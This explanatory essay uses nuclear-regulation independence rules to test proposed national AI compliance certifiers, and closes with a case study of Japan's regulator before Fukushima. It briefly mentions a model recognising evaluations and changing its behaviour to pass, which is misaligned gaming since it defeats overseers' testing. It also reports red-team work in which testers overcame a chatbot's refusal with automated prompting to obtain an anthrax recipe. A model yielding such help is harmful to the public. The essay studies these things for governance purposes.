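# Nuclear rules on regulatory independence as a test for AI compliance certifiers

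## What an AI compliance certifier would do, and why nuclear regulation is the comparison

An AI compliance certifier would be a national body that certifies to other governments that its own state is obeying an agreed international ban on some use of artificial intelligence. The job does not exist yet. The ban would cover weapons uplift, meaning the added ability that an AI model gives someone trying to build a weapon of mass destruction or mount a cyberattack. The most likely candidates for the job are the government institutes that test advanced AI models for such dangers. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted in 2026 listed similar bodies in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore.

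Other governments would have to decide whether to believe an AI compliance certifier when it vouches for the state that funds it. Countries with nuclear power have faced a similar problem for half a century. A national authority regulates reactors that its own government often wants built, and neighbouring countries can suffer if it does this badly. International nuclear law therefore contains rules on how independent a regulator must be from those who promote the industry, and the same rules can be used to test an AI certifier.

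### Tester, regulator and certifier

A tester runs experiments on an AI model and describes what it can do. A regulator has legal power over developers and can demand a model, forbid its release or punish a breach. A certifier vouches to an outside audience that someone meets a stated requirement. For AI help with weapons, the certifier would vouch to other states that its own state meets the requirement. Existing AI institutes test models, and some may have powers over developers at home, but none certifies a state.

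AI certification already exists at a smaller scale. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, reviewed the programmes of the time, which certified systems, individuals and organizations, either through a third party or by self-certification. They also warned of two common failures. A certificate may have little actual practice behind it, and a programme may miss its goal even when people carry it out faithfully. An institute that vouches for its own state is close to self-certification, because the government that employs the examiner is also being examined.

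The best-developed proposal for certifying states avoids that arrangement. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggested that governments found an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, based on their laws and their capacity to enforce them. Domestic regulators would still deal with the firms, which is meant to reassure states with leading developers, since these states fear that foreign inspectors might take industrial secrets. The same fear might also lead these states to prefer that a domestic body issue the certificate too. The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, but a ban on weapons help could hardly exclude it.

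### One state declares itself compliant

Suppose twenty states agree that no AI model under their control may give serious help with a biological weapon. One of them, State A, is home to a large AI developer. State A's testing institute declares to the other nineteen that State A complies. To do this, the institute has to obtain the models, test them, judge the results and report them. Somebody also has to act if a model fails.

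To obtain the models, a certifier first needs a list of them. "Under their control" might cover the developer's products, its unreleased models, systems that the army or the intelligence services run, and even models that anyone can download. If the government leaves its military systems off the list, the declaration can be false even if the certifier conducts every later test honestly. The developer could also undermine this step by handing over a version with stricter safeguards than its customers get, or by delivering the model so late that little time remains for testing. An institute that cannot compel a developer has to test whatever it receives. The Indian Express noted that Britain's institute has no regulatory power and that developers do not tell its researchers how they train their top models.

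How much the testing finds depends on how hard the testers try. The same article describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, which it declined to give. The experts then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. A team that had stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a pass. The institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Someone who wanted a good result for State A could therefore get one without falsifying anything, through a smaller budget, a shorter deadline or the loss of two skilled people. Even without such pressure, a model could pass a determined examiner's test by recognising it and changing its behaviour. The British institute is studying whether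 models do this.

Someone must then decide whether the result counts as *serious* help. The British institute's staff have found "major safety gaps" in every leading model they have tested. If State A's institute made similar findings and read the ban strictly, it would have to report its own state in breach almost from the first day, as would the institute of any other state with a leading developer. These institutes would have a strong incentive to read the ban loosely, and there are respectable arguments for doing so. Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not remove the operational difficulties. An official could cite that view in good faith and classify the anthrax recipe as "not serious". Another could answer that a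 recipe for use at home is exactly what the ban was meant to stop. Since both positions are defensible, the record would show little sign of it if a minister had pressed the institute to adopt the first.

Reporting would involve other parts of State A's government. The foreign ministry would probably send the declaration, and ministries edit what they send. Secrecy makes this worse, though some of it is justified, since no institute should publish the prompts that yielded a working recipe. The British institute publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. In State A, a rule that keeps a dangerous recipe secret could also cover the finding that a model produced one.

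An interested party has most to lose at the last step. At present Britain's institute passes its findings to the company, which tries to repair the model and reports back. Under the agreement, if the developer could not quickly repair a failure, State A would have to halt the model and tell nineteen governments that it was, for the time being, in breach. The developer would ask for a few more weeks. The economics ministry would point to jobs and investment, and the security services might object to telling rivals which model had failed and how. Everyone involved would find it convenient to treat the breach as a fault under repair and leave the certificate in force.

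### No such agreement exists today

As of late November 2026, states have no binding agreement that limits the weapons help AI models may give and provides for checking compliance. The nearest law is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons and obliges each party to prevent their development on its territory. That duty arguably covers help from an AI model, but the convention contains no standard for models. In *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, Prior (2026) also points out that its 189 parties have no independent inspection body. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) was still arguing on 25 November that measures to strengthen the convention must cover AI-enabled risks.

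The United States and China have gone no further than a dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Exchanging test methods could one day help a certifier, since two institutes that test the same way can compare results, but it commits neither side to a limit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had also agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI. This is one side's spoken account of an understanding about military command, and it does not address AI models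 helping people with weapons. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the summit on 19 November, President Trump opposed global regulation of AI while President Xi urged safety coordination.

Wider forums have done no better. UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, a related subject, ended in November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Those talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a text (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians called for clear and verifiable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but the heads of the big AI companies had not signed (Jackson, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, 2025). With a few weeks left,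 governments have not negotiated any. Lewis calls the hope for an agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality because he thinks the major powers do not yet share a perception of the risk, and China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss it seriously with the United States. He may prove too pessimistic. Either way, State A's certifier is still a design problem, and governments have time to get it right.

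### Why a state might want a lenient certifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. The same concern applies after they sign an agreement, because each party gains if the certifiers abroad are strict and its own is lenient.

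Financial incentives may have the same effect. Trager and colleagues want certified states to refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and to deny those states inputs such as specialised chips. This would probably reward compliance, as they intend, but it would also make a certificate valuable to a state that does not comply. Their civil aviation model shows why it matters who issues the judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international aviation standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from the United States. A bad mark for another country does little harm to the US government, whereas State A's institute would be judging State A.

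A government can also build leniency into the rules when it drafts them. According to Lewis, China always took care in conventional arms talks to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A government could likewise define "serious help" in a way that excludes its home developer's models, and the certifier could then apply that definition honestly.

States also have reasons to want a strict certifier. A certificate that nobody believes brings neither trust nor market access, and a state whose models help a terrorist make a pathogen may be the first to suffer. These reasons matter most where outsiders can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, and in this field that is hard. Lewis notes that biological weapons are difficult to verify remotely without consent, and that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil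 samples had seemed to show weapons production there. Foreign observers would have even less evidence about test results on a computer inside a ministry, so a lenient certifier could last for years before anyone had grounds to complain.

### What nuclear states learned about promotion and regulation

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to a history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a growing number of critics charged during the 1960s that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, siting and the environment were too weak. The AEC put the two roles under separate officials in 1961 and moved them to different locations in 1963, but the criticism continued. By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the roles belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the AEC through a law dated 11 October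 1974, which gave regulation to the NRC and development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). This history is directly relevant to any AI institute inside a ministry charged with growing the AI industry, because separate officials and offices did not satisfy the AEC's critics.

Other countries reached the same principle through accidents. After Three Mile Island in the United States and Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, states negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which they adopted in 1994. It had 95 parties by April 2024, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in its *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). The IAEA serves as the convention's secretariat, publishes nuclear safety standards, and runs safeguards, the inspections that verify that states do not divert nuclear material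 to weapons. Article 8 of the convention requires each state to keep its regulator effectively separate from the bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. Japan joined the convention but kept its regulator inside the industry ministry until after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

The convention also contains the closest existing thing to a certifier. Each state submits a national report on how it meets its obligations, which the regulatory body should write under the IAEA's guidance. The other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss it at a review meeting. So a national authority already reports on its own country's conduct to foreign governments, which have a regular opportunity to challenge its account.

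The comparison with nuclear regulation is limited because the state itself may threaten an AI ban. No government wants a reactor to melt down, so the pressure on a nuclear regulator comes mostly from cost, schedule and politicians who favor the industry. But a government might well want a model that can help with a weapon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats well-resourced states as the main potential violators of such agreements, and calls for compliance that other countries can verify instead of taking it on trust. Rules that make a regulator independent of an industry may not make it independent of the army or the head of government.

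Anyone judging a proposed certifier therefore needs to know whether today's testing institutes would pass nuclear law's tests for a regulator's independence. They also need to know whether passing every test would be enough for a rival government to accept an institute's word about the state that created it.

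## Eight tests of independence drawn from the nuclear rules

Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety sets out a state's obligations to its nuclear regulator, and the IAEA's safety standards describe in much more detail what a regulator needs to decide independently. Governments developed both with reactors in mind, but most of the conditions also apply to a body that tests AI models. Together they give eight tests for judging a proposed certifier.

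### What Article 8 requires

Article 8(1) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to set up or designate a regulatory body to carry out its nuclear safety law, and to give it "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". Article 8(2) requires each party to take "the appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any other organization concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) contains the official text and records of the negotiation.

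For an institute inside a ministry, the most important word in Article 8(2) is "functions". The article does not mention ministries, buildings or legal status, so a state that keeps its regulator in a larger department, as Japan did with its pre-Fukushima regulator NISA, is not automatically in breach. The state must still show that the separation is effective, but the convention does not define "effective". Article 2 defines only a nuclear installation, a regulatory body and a licence.

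Under that definition, a regulatory body is any body or bodies with legal authority to grant licences and regulate nuclear plants. A state may divide the work among several authorities, but an organization that cannot grant or refuse a licence does not count. Article 7 adds inspection and enforcement, up to the withdrawal of a licence. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory power, so it would fall outside the definition however independent it was.

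Article 8(2) also covers "utilization", which is wider than promotion and includes electricity companies as well as energy ministries. In an AI agreement, the same word would include an army or intelligence service that uses advanced models. It never covered such bodies in nuclear law, because the convention applies only to civil power plants on land.

### How strictly to read "effective separation"

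The early conference record does little to clarify the phrase. A group of experts drafted the convention at seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994, and 83 states sent delegations to the conference that adopted it that June. None of the first three sets of amendments touched Article 8(2). India wanted to change one word in an article on summary reports, Spain and 16 other states wanted the secretariat to translate national reports, and Russia proposed sixteen changes, one of which reworded a cross-reference in Article 8(1). The phrase therefore has to be interpreted from its wording and purpose. The convention also gives no court the power to settle disagreements about its meaning, since Article 29 only requires the parties to consult each other at one of their meetings.

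On a loose reading, a state complies if different people do the regulating and the promoting, even under one minister. The word "functions" supports this, and so does "appropriate steps", which leaves the method to each state. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive convention" and commits the parties to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), sent to the Senate for ratification, explains that countries would join early, apply the principles while they built up their own safety systems, and improve over time under regular review. The department had in mind countries with older Soviet-designed reactors, some of whose regulators were only emerging. A reading that put those countries in breach on the first day would probably have kept them from joining.

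On a strict reading, separate offices under one minister are not enough, because if they were, "effective" would add nothing to "separation". The rule's purpose supports this reading. The IAEA's 2018 guide GSG-12, *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, gives the primary reason for independence: a regulator must be able to judge and enforce without unwarranted pressure from interests that may conflict with safety. It adds that public trust depends on whether people see the regulator as independent of both the industry and the government agencies that promote it. A minister responsible for both regulation and promotion can always settle a dispute between them in private. The State Department's summary of Article 8(2) is firmer than the treaty, since it has parties "ensure" the separation and omits "appropriate steps", although this may only result from shortening.

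The loose reading seems right about breach, since the negotiators could easily have forbidden a regulator inside a promoting ministry if they had wanted to. But the strict reading is right that separation is ultimately "effective" only if the promoter cannot sway the regulator's decisions. The strict reading is also more useful for an AI certifier. Foreign governments cannot see a minister's private restraint, so a separation that depends on it gives them no assurance. The tests below therefore treat a certifier's placement inside a ministry as a warning sign, and a promoting minister's control over its money, appointments or findings as strong evidence of failure.

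### The IAEA standards and their legal force

The IAEA issues its safety standards in three tiers. Safety Fundamentals state principles, Safety Requirements contain "shall" statements, and Safety Guides contain "should" statements. The main text on regulators is a Safety Requirements document, *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), which specialists call GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1).

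Requirement 3 of GSR Part 1 obliges the government to establish a regulatory body by law and give it authority, competence and resources, much as Article 8(1) does. Requirement 4 goes further than Article 8(2). The government must make the regulator effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from any entity whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence those decisions. A treasury that wants cheap electricity could be such an entity even if it never promotes a reactor. Under paragraph 2.7, no regulator will be entirely separate from the rest of government, but it must still be able to decide without undue pressure or constraint. The eight tests rest mostly on paragraphs 2.8 to 2.10 and 2.13, which set out the conditions for this independence.

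Requirements 17 and 18 cover the regulator's own conduct. Under Requirement 17, it must work in a way that does not compromise its independence. Paragraphs 4.6 to 4.10 require it to prevent or resolve conflicts of interest, take special care with staff who come from the companies it regulates, and keep a clear separation from organizations that run or promote nuclear facilities. It must also intervene against significant radiation risks whatever the cost to the operator. Under Requirement 18, it must employ enough qualified people for the work.

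An earlier advisory report, *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (INSAG-17, 2003), from the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, proposed that states first put the basic principles into law. Regulators should then follow them up through systematic quality management of their daily work.

These texts differ in legal force. The convention binds the states that have joined it. The IAEA's standards bind the agency in its own operations, and they bind states only in operations that the agency assists. Otherwise, a state may write the standards into its own law or treat them as a reference. INSAG-17 is only advice. The convention's preamble links the treaty to the standards by citing international safety guidelines as guidance on current ways of reaching a high level of safety. Ignoring GSR Part 1 would not by itself break the convention, but a state that did so would have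 to explain why when other parties reviewed its report.

The nuclear rules are useful as a yardstick because rival governments already know them, though they don't bind AI institutes. All IAEA member states, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Japan, may nominate experts to the committees that review the standards and may comment on drafts. China would therefore have more reason to accept a test drawn from these standards than a new one written by an American think tank, and the United States would have more reason to accept it than one written by a Chinese think tank.

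The list of eight tests and the two grades that go with it are this reference's own, not the IAEA's. In the sources, an "authorized party" is the operator or other organization with permission to run a facility or carry out an activity. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the developer and any state agency that runs its own models.

### Separation from promotion

The test is whether anyone whose job is to help the AI industry grow, or to use its models, can direct the institute. It comes from Article 8(2), Requirement 4, and the rule on clear separation from promoters in paragraphs 4.6 to 4.10. The evidence is in the document that created the institute, the goals of its parent ministry, and the rules for appointing and dismissing its head.

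Appointment by ministers cannot count as a failure by itself, because it is the usual arrangement. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy states, surveyed 48 public regulators in 26 countries and found that the executive appointed the head in most cases. Parliament did so in 15% of cases, and only eight regulators used a search committee to hire a new chair. It matters more whether the appointing minister also courts AI companies.

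An institute could be a separate agency by statute and still fail this test of independence if its head sits on the ministry's investment board, or if the ministry decides which test results to announce and when.

### Legal powers

Article 8(1) calls for "adequate authority", and Requirement 3 repeats the point. Under paragraph 2.13, the regulator must have the legal authority to require all necessary safety information, even when a supplier regards it as proprietary, and to enter the premises of designers, suppliers and contractors for inspections. The IAEA's *Regulatory framework*, an online guide to the requirements, also lists Requirements 27 to 29 on inspections. Regulators must inspect to verify compliance, both on a planned programme and in response to events, with and without notice, and in proportion to the risk.

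An AI institute with equivalent powers could demand an unreleased model, a version without the safeguards that customers get, and records of how the developer trained the model. It could inspect the developer unannounced and stop a release. Its powers would also have to cover military and intelligence models.

A statute shows that the powers exist, but grading their use requires a list of occasions on which the institute demanded something a developer did not want to give. Some institutes might have strong powers and never use them, because day-to-day testing depends on goodwill and a formal demand would damage it. A law might also require the minister to sign each demand, which would let the minister decide whether the institute's powers are used.

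### Resources

Article 8(1) requires financial and human resources, and paragraph 2.8 requires that the regulator have access to enough money to do its work properly. The more detailed IAEA guide calls adequate and stable financing "fundamental to independence" and says states should define the funding mechanism in law. The parts of government that develop, promote or operate nuclear technology should not set the regulator's budget or have to approve it. The government may fix the total, but the regulator should be free to move money between its activities. Fees may pay for some of the work, but the budget should not depend on fines, presumably because the regulator would then profit from finding breaches.

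Few regulators of any kind have very secure funding. In the OECD survey, 88% received annual rather than multi-year funding, which the OECD says could allow undue influence. An AI institute with a yearly budget would therefore share this weakness with many respected bodies, and a reader should look at who proposes the budget and what happened to it after an unwelcome finding.

The relevant comparison is between the institute's spending over several years and the number of models it had to test. A government could guarantee a fixed sum by law and let the workload outgrow it. It could also leave the budget unchanged but ration the computing power that the institute borrows from a state laboratory. An institute that relied on a developer for free computing or free access would have a similar problem, except that a company would control the resources instead of a ministry.

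### Competence

The IAEA treats competence and independence together. A regulator that cannot check an operator's calculation has to accept it. Article 8(1), paragraph 2.8 and Requirement 18 all demand competent staff, and in GSG-12 the IAEA writes that independent decisions depend greatly on them. The guide lists scientific and technical skill, knowledge of the regulated organizations, and skill in applying regulatory procedures lawfully. Managers should have the authority to keep enough people with these skills.

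The regulator may buy outside advice if the advice is impartial and free of conflicts of interest (GSR Part 1, Requirement 20). The regulator remains responsible and needs enough knowledge of its own to judge the advice.

The best evidence of an AI institute's competence is whether its testers find dangerous abilities that the developer missed or did not report. Staff numbers, vacancies, pay and departures are also useful evidence. An institute could look competent on an organization chart but have only borrowed experts who return to their companies after six months, or a team that can run only the developer's own test suite, and its official reports would then repeat what the developer already knew.

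### Freedom of decision

Paragraph 2.7 protects decisions from undue pressure or constraint. Paragraph 2.8 requires that the regulator be able to make its own judgements at every stage of a facility's life and remain free of pressure from political circumstances, economic conditions, government departments and authorized parties. To protect this freedom in law, the IAEA guide suggests procedures for recording and publishing decisions with their legal and technical reasons.

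The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *CNSC Independence* (2007) distinguishes institutional independence, roughly the standing of the organization, from adjudicative independence, roughly the freedom of the people who decide a case. Both help keep decisions unbiased. An AI institute could have institutional independence without adjudicative independence if its board were secure but a senior manager could quietly move an awkward test to another team.

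The IAEA wants regulators to make their own decisions but still answer to the government and the public through audits, peer reviews with published results, and a direct reporting line to the highest levels of government. A minister can hold the institute to account by asking it to explain a finding, but asking it to change the finding is interference. The record may not show which request the minister made, so the best evidence of independence is a written finding that went against a large developer or the government, together with proof that it took effect.

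A state could formally meet this test by forbidding ministers to instruct the institute on any result, but still have a ministry write a lenient definition of "serious" weapons help.

### Freedom to report

Under paragraph 2.8, the regulator must be able to give government bodies independent advice and reports on safety. It must also be able to deal directly with regulators in other states and with international organizations. In GSG-12, the IAEA adds that the regulator should have the authority to tell the public about risks, its decisions and how it reaches them.

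This test matters more for an AI certifier than for a nuclear regulator, because the certifier's whole purpose is to report to foreign governments. Evidence of independence would include a legal right to send findings abroad without another ministry's approval, and published reports that embarrassed someone. A long series of favourable reports shows little, since a censored institute would also produce one.

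The test cannot require an institute to publish everything. Article 27 of the convention lets states protect information about national security, commercial secrets and personal data, and an AI agreement would need a similar rule that protects working recipes but not findings. For example, a treaty partner needs to know that "Model X gave serious help with a pathogen", and publishing that finding would be of very little use to a terrorist. A law could seem to grant a broad right to publish without making this distinction, for instance by allowing publication "subject to security review" with no deadline for the reviewers and no duty to give reasons.

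### No conflicting duties

Paragraph 2.9 forbids a government to give the regulator any responsibility that might conflict with regulating safety. This rule concerns the institute's own duties, whereas separation from promotion concerns the power other bodies have over it. An institute could therefore be fully separate from every ministry and still break the rule on duties.

A duty to raise public confidence in home-grown AI would conflict with certifying, because each bad finding lowers that confidence. A duty to help the security services exploit dangerous abilities would be worse, because the same staff would look for models' ability to help with weapons and hide it from treaty partners. Helping developers repair their models is harder to judge. It makes models safer, and the IAEA notes in GSG-12 that independence does not imply an adversarial relationship with authorized parties. But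 an institute that designs a repair and then certifies the repaired model is judging its own work. A sensible grade would depend on whether different people designed the repair and certified the model.

Evidence for this test can come from the institute's founding document, its annual plan and, if disclosed, its division of staff time. A mandate that mentions only safety counts for less if the ministry also sets the institute yearly targets for supporting exports.

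### No staff interests

Paragraph 2.10 bars the regulator's staff from any direct or indirect interest in facilities, activities or authorized parties beyond what regulation itself requires. For AI, such interests would include shares and stock options in developers, paid advice to them, and probably the promise of a later job. The nuclear rules allow regulators to hire people from industry, but call for special care in recruiting them and for training that stresses the regulator's independence.

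Many governments do less than that. Over half of the regulators in the OECD survey placed no restrictions on the jobs that professional staff held before or after working for them. Strict limits would be especially awkward for an AI institute, since many people who know how to test an advanced model learned it at a developer, and a long ban on returning might deter them from applying. Strict limits can therefore make an institute less competent, and a fair grader should consider both its limits and its competence before faulting it for either.

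Rules on shareholdings, disclosure and waiting periods show how independent the institute is in law, but it could meet a disclosure rule with forms that nobody checks. Evidence of its independence in practice includes how often it grants exceptions and where its senior staff go when they leave.

### Two grades for each test

The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* says that what marks out an independent regulator "is not simply institutional design". Influence also comes through daily dealings with ministries, companies and users. Each test therefore has two grades, one in law for what the rules guarantee and one in practice for what the record shows.

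A test is met in law when a statute, or another rule that the promoting ministry cannot change alone, guarantees the condition. It is partly met when the guarantee has a serious gap or rests on something weaker, such as a published policy or an agreement with developers. Otherwise it is not met.

A test is met when public evidence shows that the condition held, preferably at a time when someone powerful wanted it not to. It is partly met when the record is mixed, and not met when the record shows failure. If there is too little evidence to judge, the grade is "not shown". This is a poor grade for a certifier, because a distrustful government will not assume good intentions without evidence, but a new institute can hardly avoid it.

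The grades do not add up to a score, because the conditions in paragraph 2.8 apply together. A large budget does not make up for a minister's power to suppress an institute's findings. Two careful readers could disagree over "partly met", so a grader should state the evidence beside the grade.

### A worked example

In State A, the imaginary country with a large AI developer, the institute is a distinct agency by statute. The technology minister, who also runs a scheme to attract AI companies, appoints its head for five years and can dismiss the head only for misconduct. Officials from that scheme sit in on the institute's planning meetings. The institute can demand any commercial model, released or not, but no military one, and it has used this power twice against unwilling developers.

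The same minister proposes its budget each year and parliament votes on it. The institute has received all the funding it asked for three years in a row, including the year after it criticized the home developer. The statute lets it set its own salaries and hire the staff it needs, and its testers have found dangerous behaviour that the developer missed.

The statute also forbids ministers to instruct the institute on results. Last year the head held back a finding for eight weeks after the ministry asked for "further consultation", and then released it unchanged. No law lets the institute write to foreign governments, so its reports to them go through the foreign ministry, which once removed a paragraph. One clause requires the institute to build trust in national AI products, and nobody outside knows how much effort it puts into that. Staff must sell their shares in developers, and a public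 register shows that all have done so except one senior recruit, who received a waiver.

| Test | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from promotion | Partly met | Not met |
| Legal powers | Partly met | Partly met |
| Resources | Not met | Met |
| Competence | Met | Met |
| Freedom of decision | Met | Partly met |
| Freedom to report | Not met | Not met |
| No conflicting duties | Not met | Not shown |
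| No staff interests | Met | Partly met |

The budget gets opposite grades for law and practice. Three good years under a friendly minister are real evidence, but the next minister could cut the request without breaking any rule. On freedom of decision, the law is sound but the head gave way for eight weeks. Under an agreement that required prompt notice of a breach, eight weeks might be long enough for the developer to repair the model and for the other parties never to learn of the breach.

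Another government could reasonably trust this institute's technical work on commercial models, but it should not accept the institute's declaration that State A complies with the ban. The institute has never examined a military model, and the foreign ministry can edit the declaration before anyone abroad reads it.

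## Japan's NISA: how a regulator inside the industry ministry failed before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and the tsunami flooded its emergency generators. Workers could no longer cool the reactors properly, and three reactors suffered core damage. About 150,000 people had to leave the area, according to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), by a commission that Japan's parliament set up.

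The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. If the eight tests work, NISA should fail most of them, for reasons that match what went wrong at Fukushima.

### A regulator attached to the energy agency

Japan created NISA by law in 2001 and attached it to METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE). METI and ANRE both set energy policy and promoted nuclear energy. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), a review by a team of foreign regulators, describes the arrangement. NISA's authority came from the METI minister, who delegated the work to it but signed the reactor licences. If safety and promotion conflicted, the law required the minister to put safety first.

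By 2007 NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety, in two groups. METI hired the "policy makers" straight from university for careers across several of its departments. The "experts" joined in mid-career, mostly from the private sector, including reactor makers and operators. Under a government rule, staff changed jobs every two or three years. Experts moved around within NISA, but after about three years a policy maker could go to another part of METI. A policy maker who had forced an expensive repair on a power company might therefore soon be working for METI officials whose energy plans the repair had upset.

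Two other bodies shared the work with NISA. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, with about 460 staff, carried out some inspections and checked the operators' calculations. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), with about 110 staff, was in the Cabinet Office, outside METI. It wrote the guides that NISA used as licensing criteria, reviewed every licence application a second time, and could require reports from NISA. The minister had to consider the NSC's opinion but did not have to follow it.

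The NSC was formally a check on the ministry, but the foreign regulators learned that the bodies involved in licensing had always reached a consensus, so nobody knew what would happen if they disagreed. The team also found the responsibilities of the various bodies "intertwined" and recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the NSC.

### How parliament investigated

Japan's parliament, the Diet, created the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) by a law of 30 October 2011. Its ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, lawyers and a former diplomat, and its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, was a medical doctor. The commission could ask the Diet to use parliament's investigative powers to obtain documents, and it needed to do so.

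In about six months the commission held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, visited nuclear plants nine times, and sent three teams abroad. It also received 10,633 replies to a survey of residents, which mostly concerns the evacuation. Its findings on regulation came from documents and from people who had held responsible positions in the government, the regulators and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant. After a disaster, such witnesses have strong reason to blame someone else, so the documents probably deserve more weight than the interviews.

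NAIIC concluded that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It called the regulators' independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear power, and operators "a mockery". The best way to judge these findings is to look at what NISA did when it learned of particular dangers.

### Earthquake standards

Engineers designed the oldest Fukushima reactors in the 1960s to withstand ground acceleration of 265 gal, roughly a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. In 2006 the NSC issued a revised earthquake guideline, and NISA told operators to check their plants against it. In March 2008 TEPCO sent an interim report on Unit 5, declaring the reactor safe under an assumed shock of 600 gal. TEPCO had examined only the reactor building and seven of the many important pieces of safety equipment, but NISA accepted the report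 in 2009.

The official deadline for the full checks was June 2009. TEPCO sent similarly limited reports on the other reactors and decided internally to finish the full checks by January 2016. It already knew that meeting the guideline would take many reinforcements, but it had made none of them on Units 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck. NISA had recognized that the work was necessary but left the company to do it voluntarily.

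A regulator that was independent in practice could have published a deadline and demanded an explanation when TEPCO missed it. NISA might have had trouble going further, because Japan seems to have lacked proper rules for bringing old reactors up to new standards. NAIIC recommended that the Diet create such rules. Part of this failure therefore lay in the law, and moving NISA to another ministry would not have fixed that part.

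The delay may not have affected the accident. NAIIC thought the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, but three other Japanese investigations found this unlikely or rejected it.

### Tsunami warnings

The tsunami case is more serious because that danger materialized. From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They also knew that a wave higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage a reactor core.

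The estimate came from a method developed by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Power companies were improperly involved in choosing the method, according to NAIIC, and NISA adopted it as a standard without checking whether it was valid. In the same year, TEPCO's own engineers presented a simulation of a larger tsunami than the company had assumed. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), an article that compares the four main inquiries, reports that a private investigation found senior officials had dismissed the simulation as "academic".

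TEPCO then argued that a large tsunami was improbable, using what NAIIC called a biased calculation. But it also argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to justify spending money on defences. Together, these arguments could postpone action indefinitely. NISA knew that TEPCO was delaying but gave it no specific instructions. It told the public nothing about its evaluations of the plant's tsunami defences and kept no records of them.

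An independent NISA could have refused to let the industry help write the standard for its own plants. It could also have published the 2006 warning, which would have let seismologists, local governors and foreign regulators ask why no one had acted on it. Only TEPCO's managers and NISA knew about the simulation, and the managers would have found it much harder to ignore if newspapers had reported it.

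### The blackout rule

NAIIC found that NISA had told operators they need not plan for a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a nuclear plant, because it was improbable and other measures were in place. NISA then asked the operators to write the report explaining why. It did not answer several requests for the evidence, and the commission had to use its legal right to obtain it. The summary of the findings gives no date for NISA's exchange with the operators, which may go back to the 1990s, before NISA existed. If so, NISA inherited the arrangement and did not question it.

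Regulators also deferred to operators on severe accidents, in which a reactor core is badly damaged. In 1991 an NSC panel stated that operators should plan for these accidents themselves, without detailed regulation. NISA kept this policy, and in 2007 the foreign regulators noted that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to survive. The stated reason was that preventive measures already made the plants safe enough. Some of the emergency equipment that operators installed voluntarily was weaker than the equipment for normal operation, which had to meet legal requirements.

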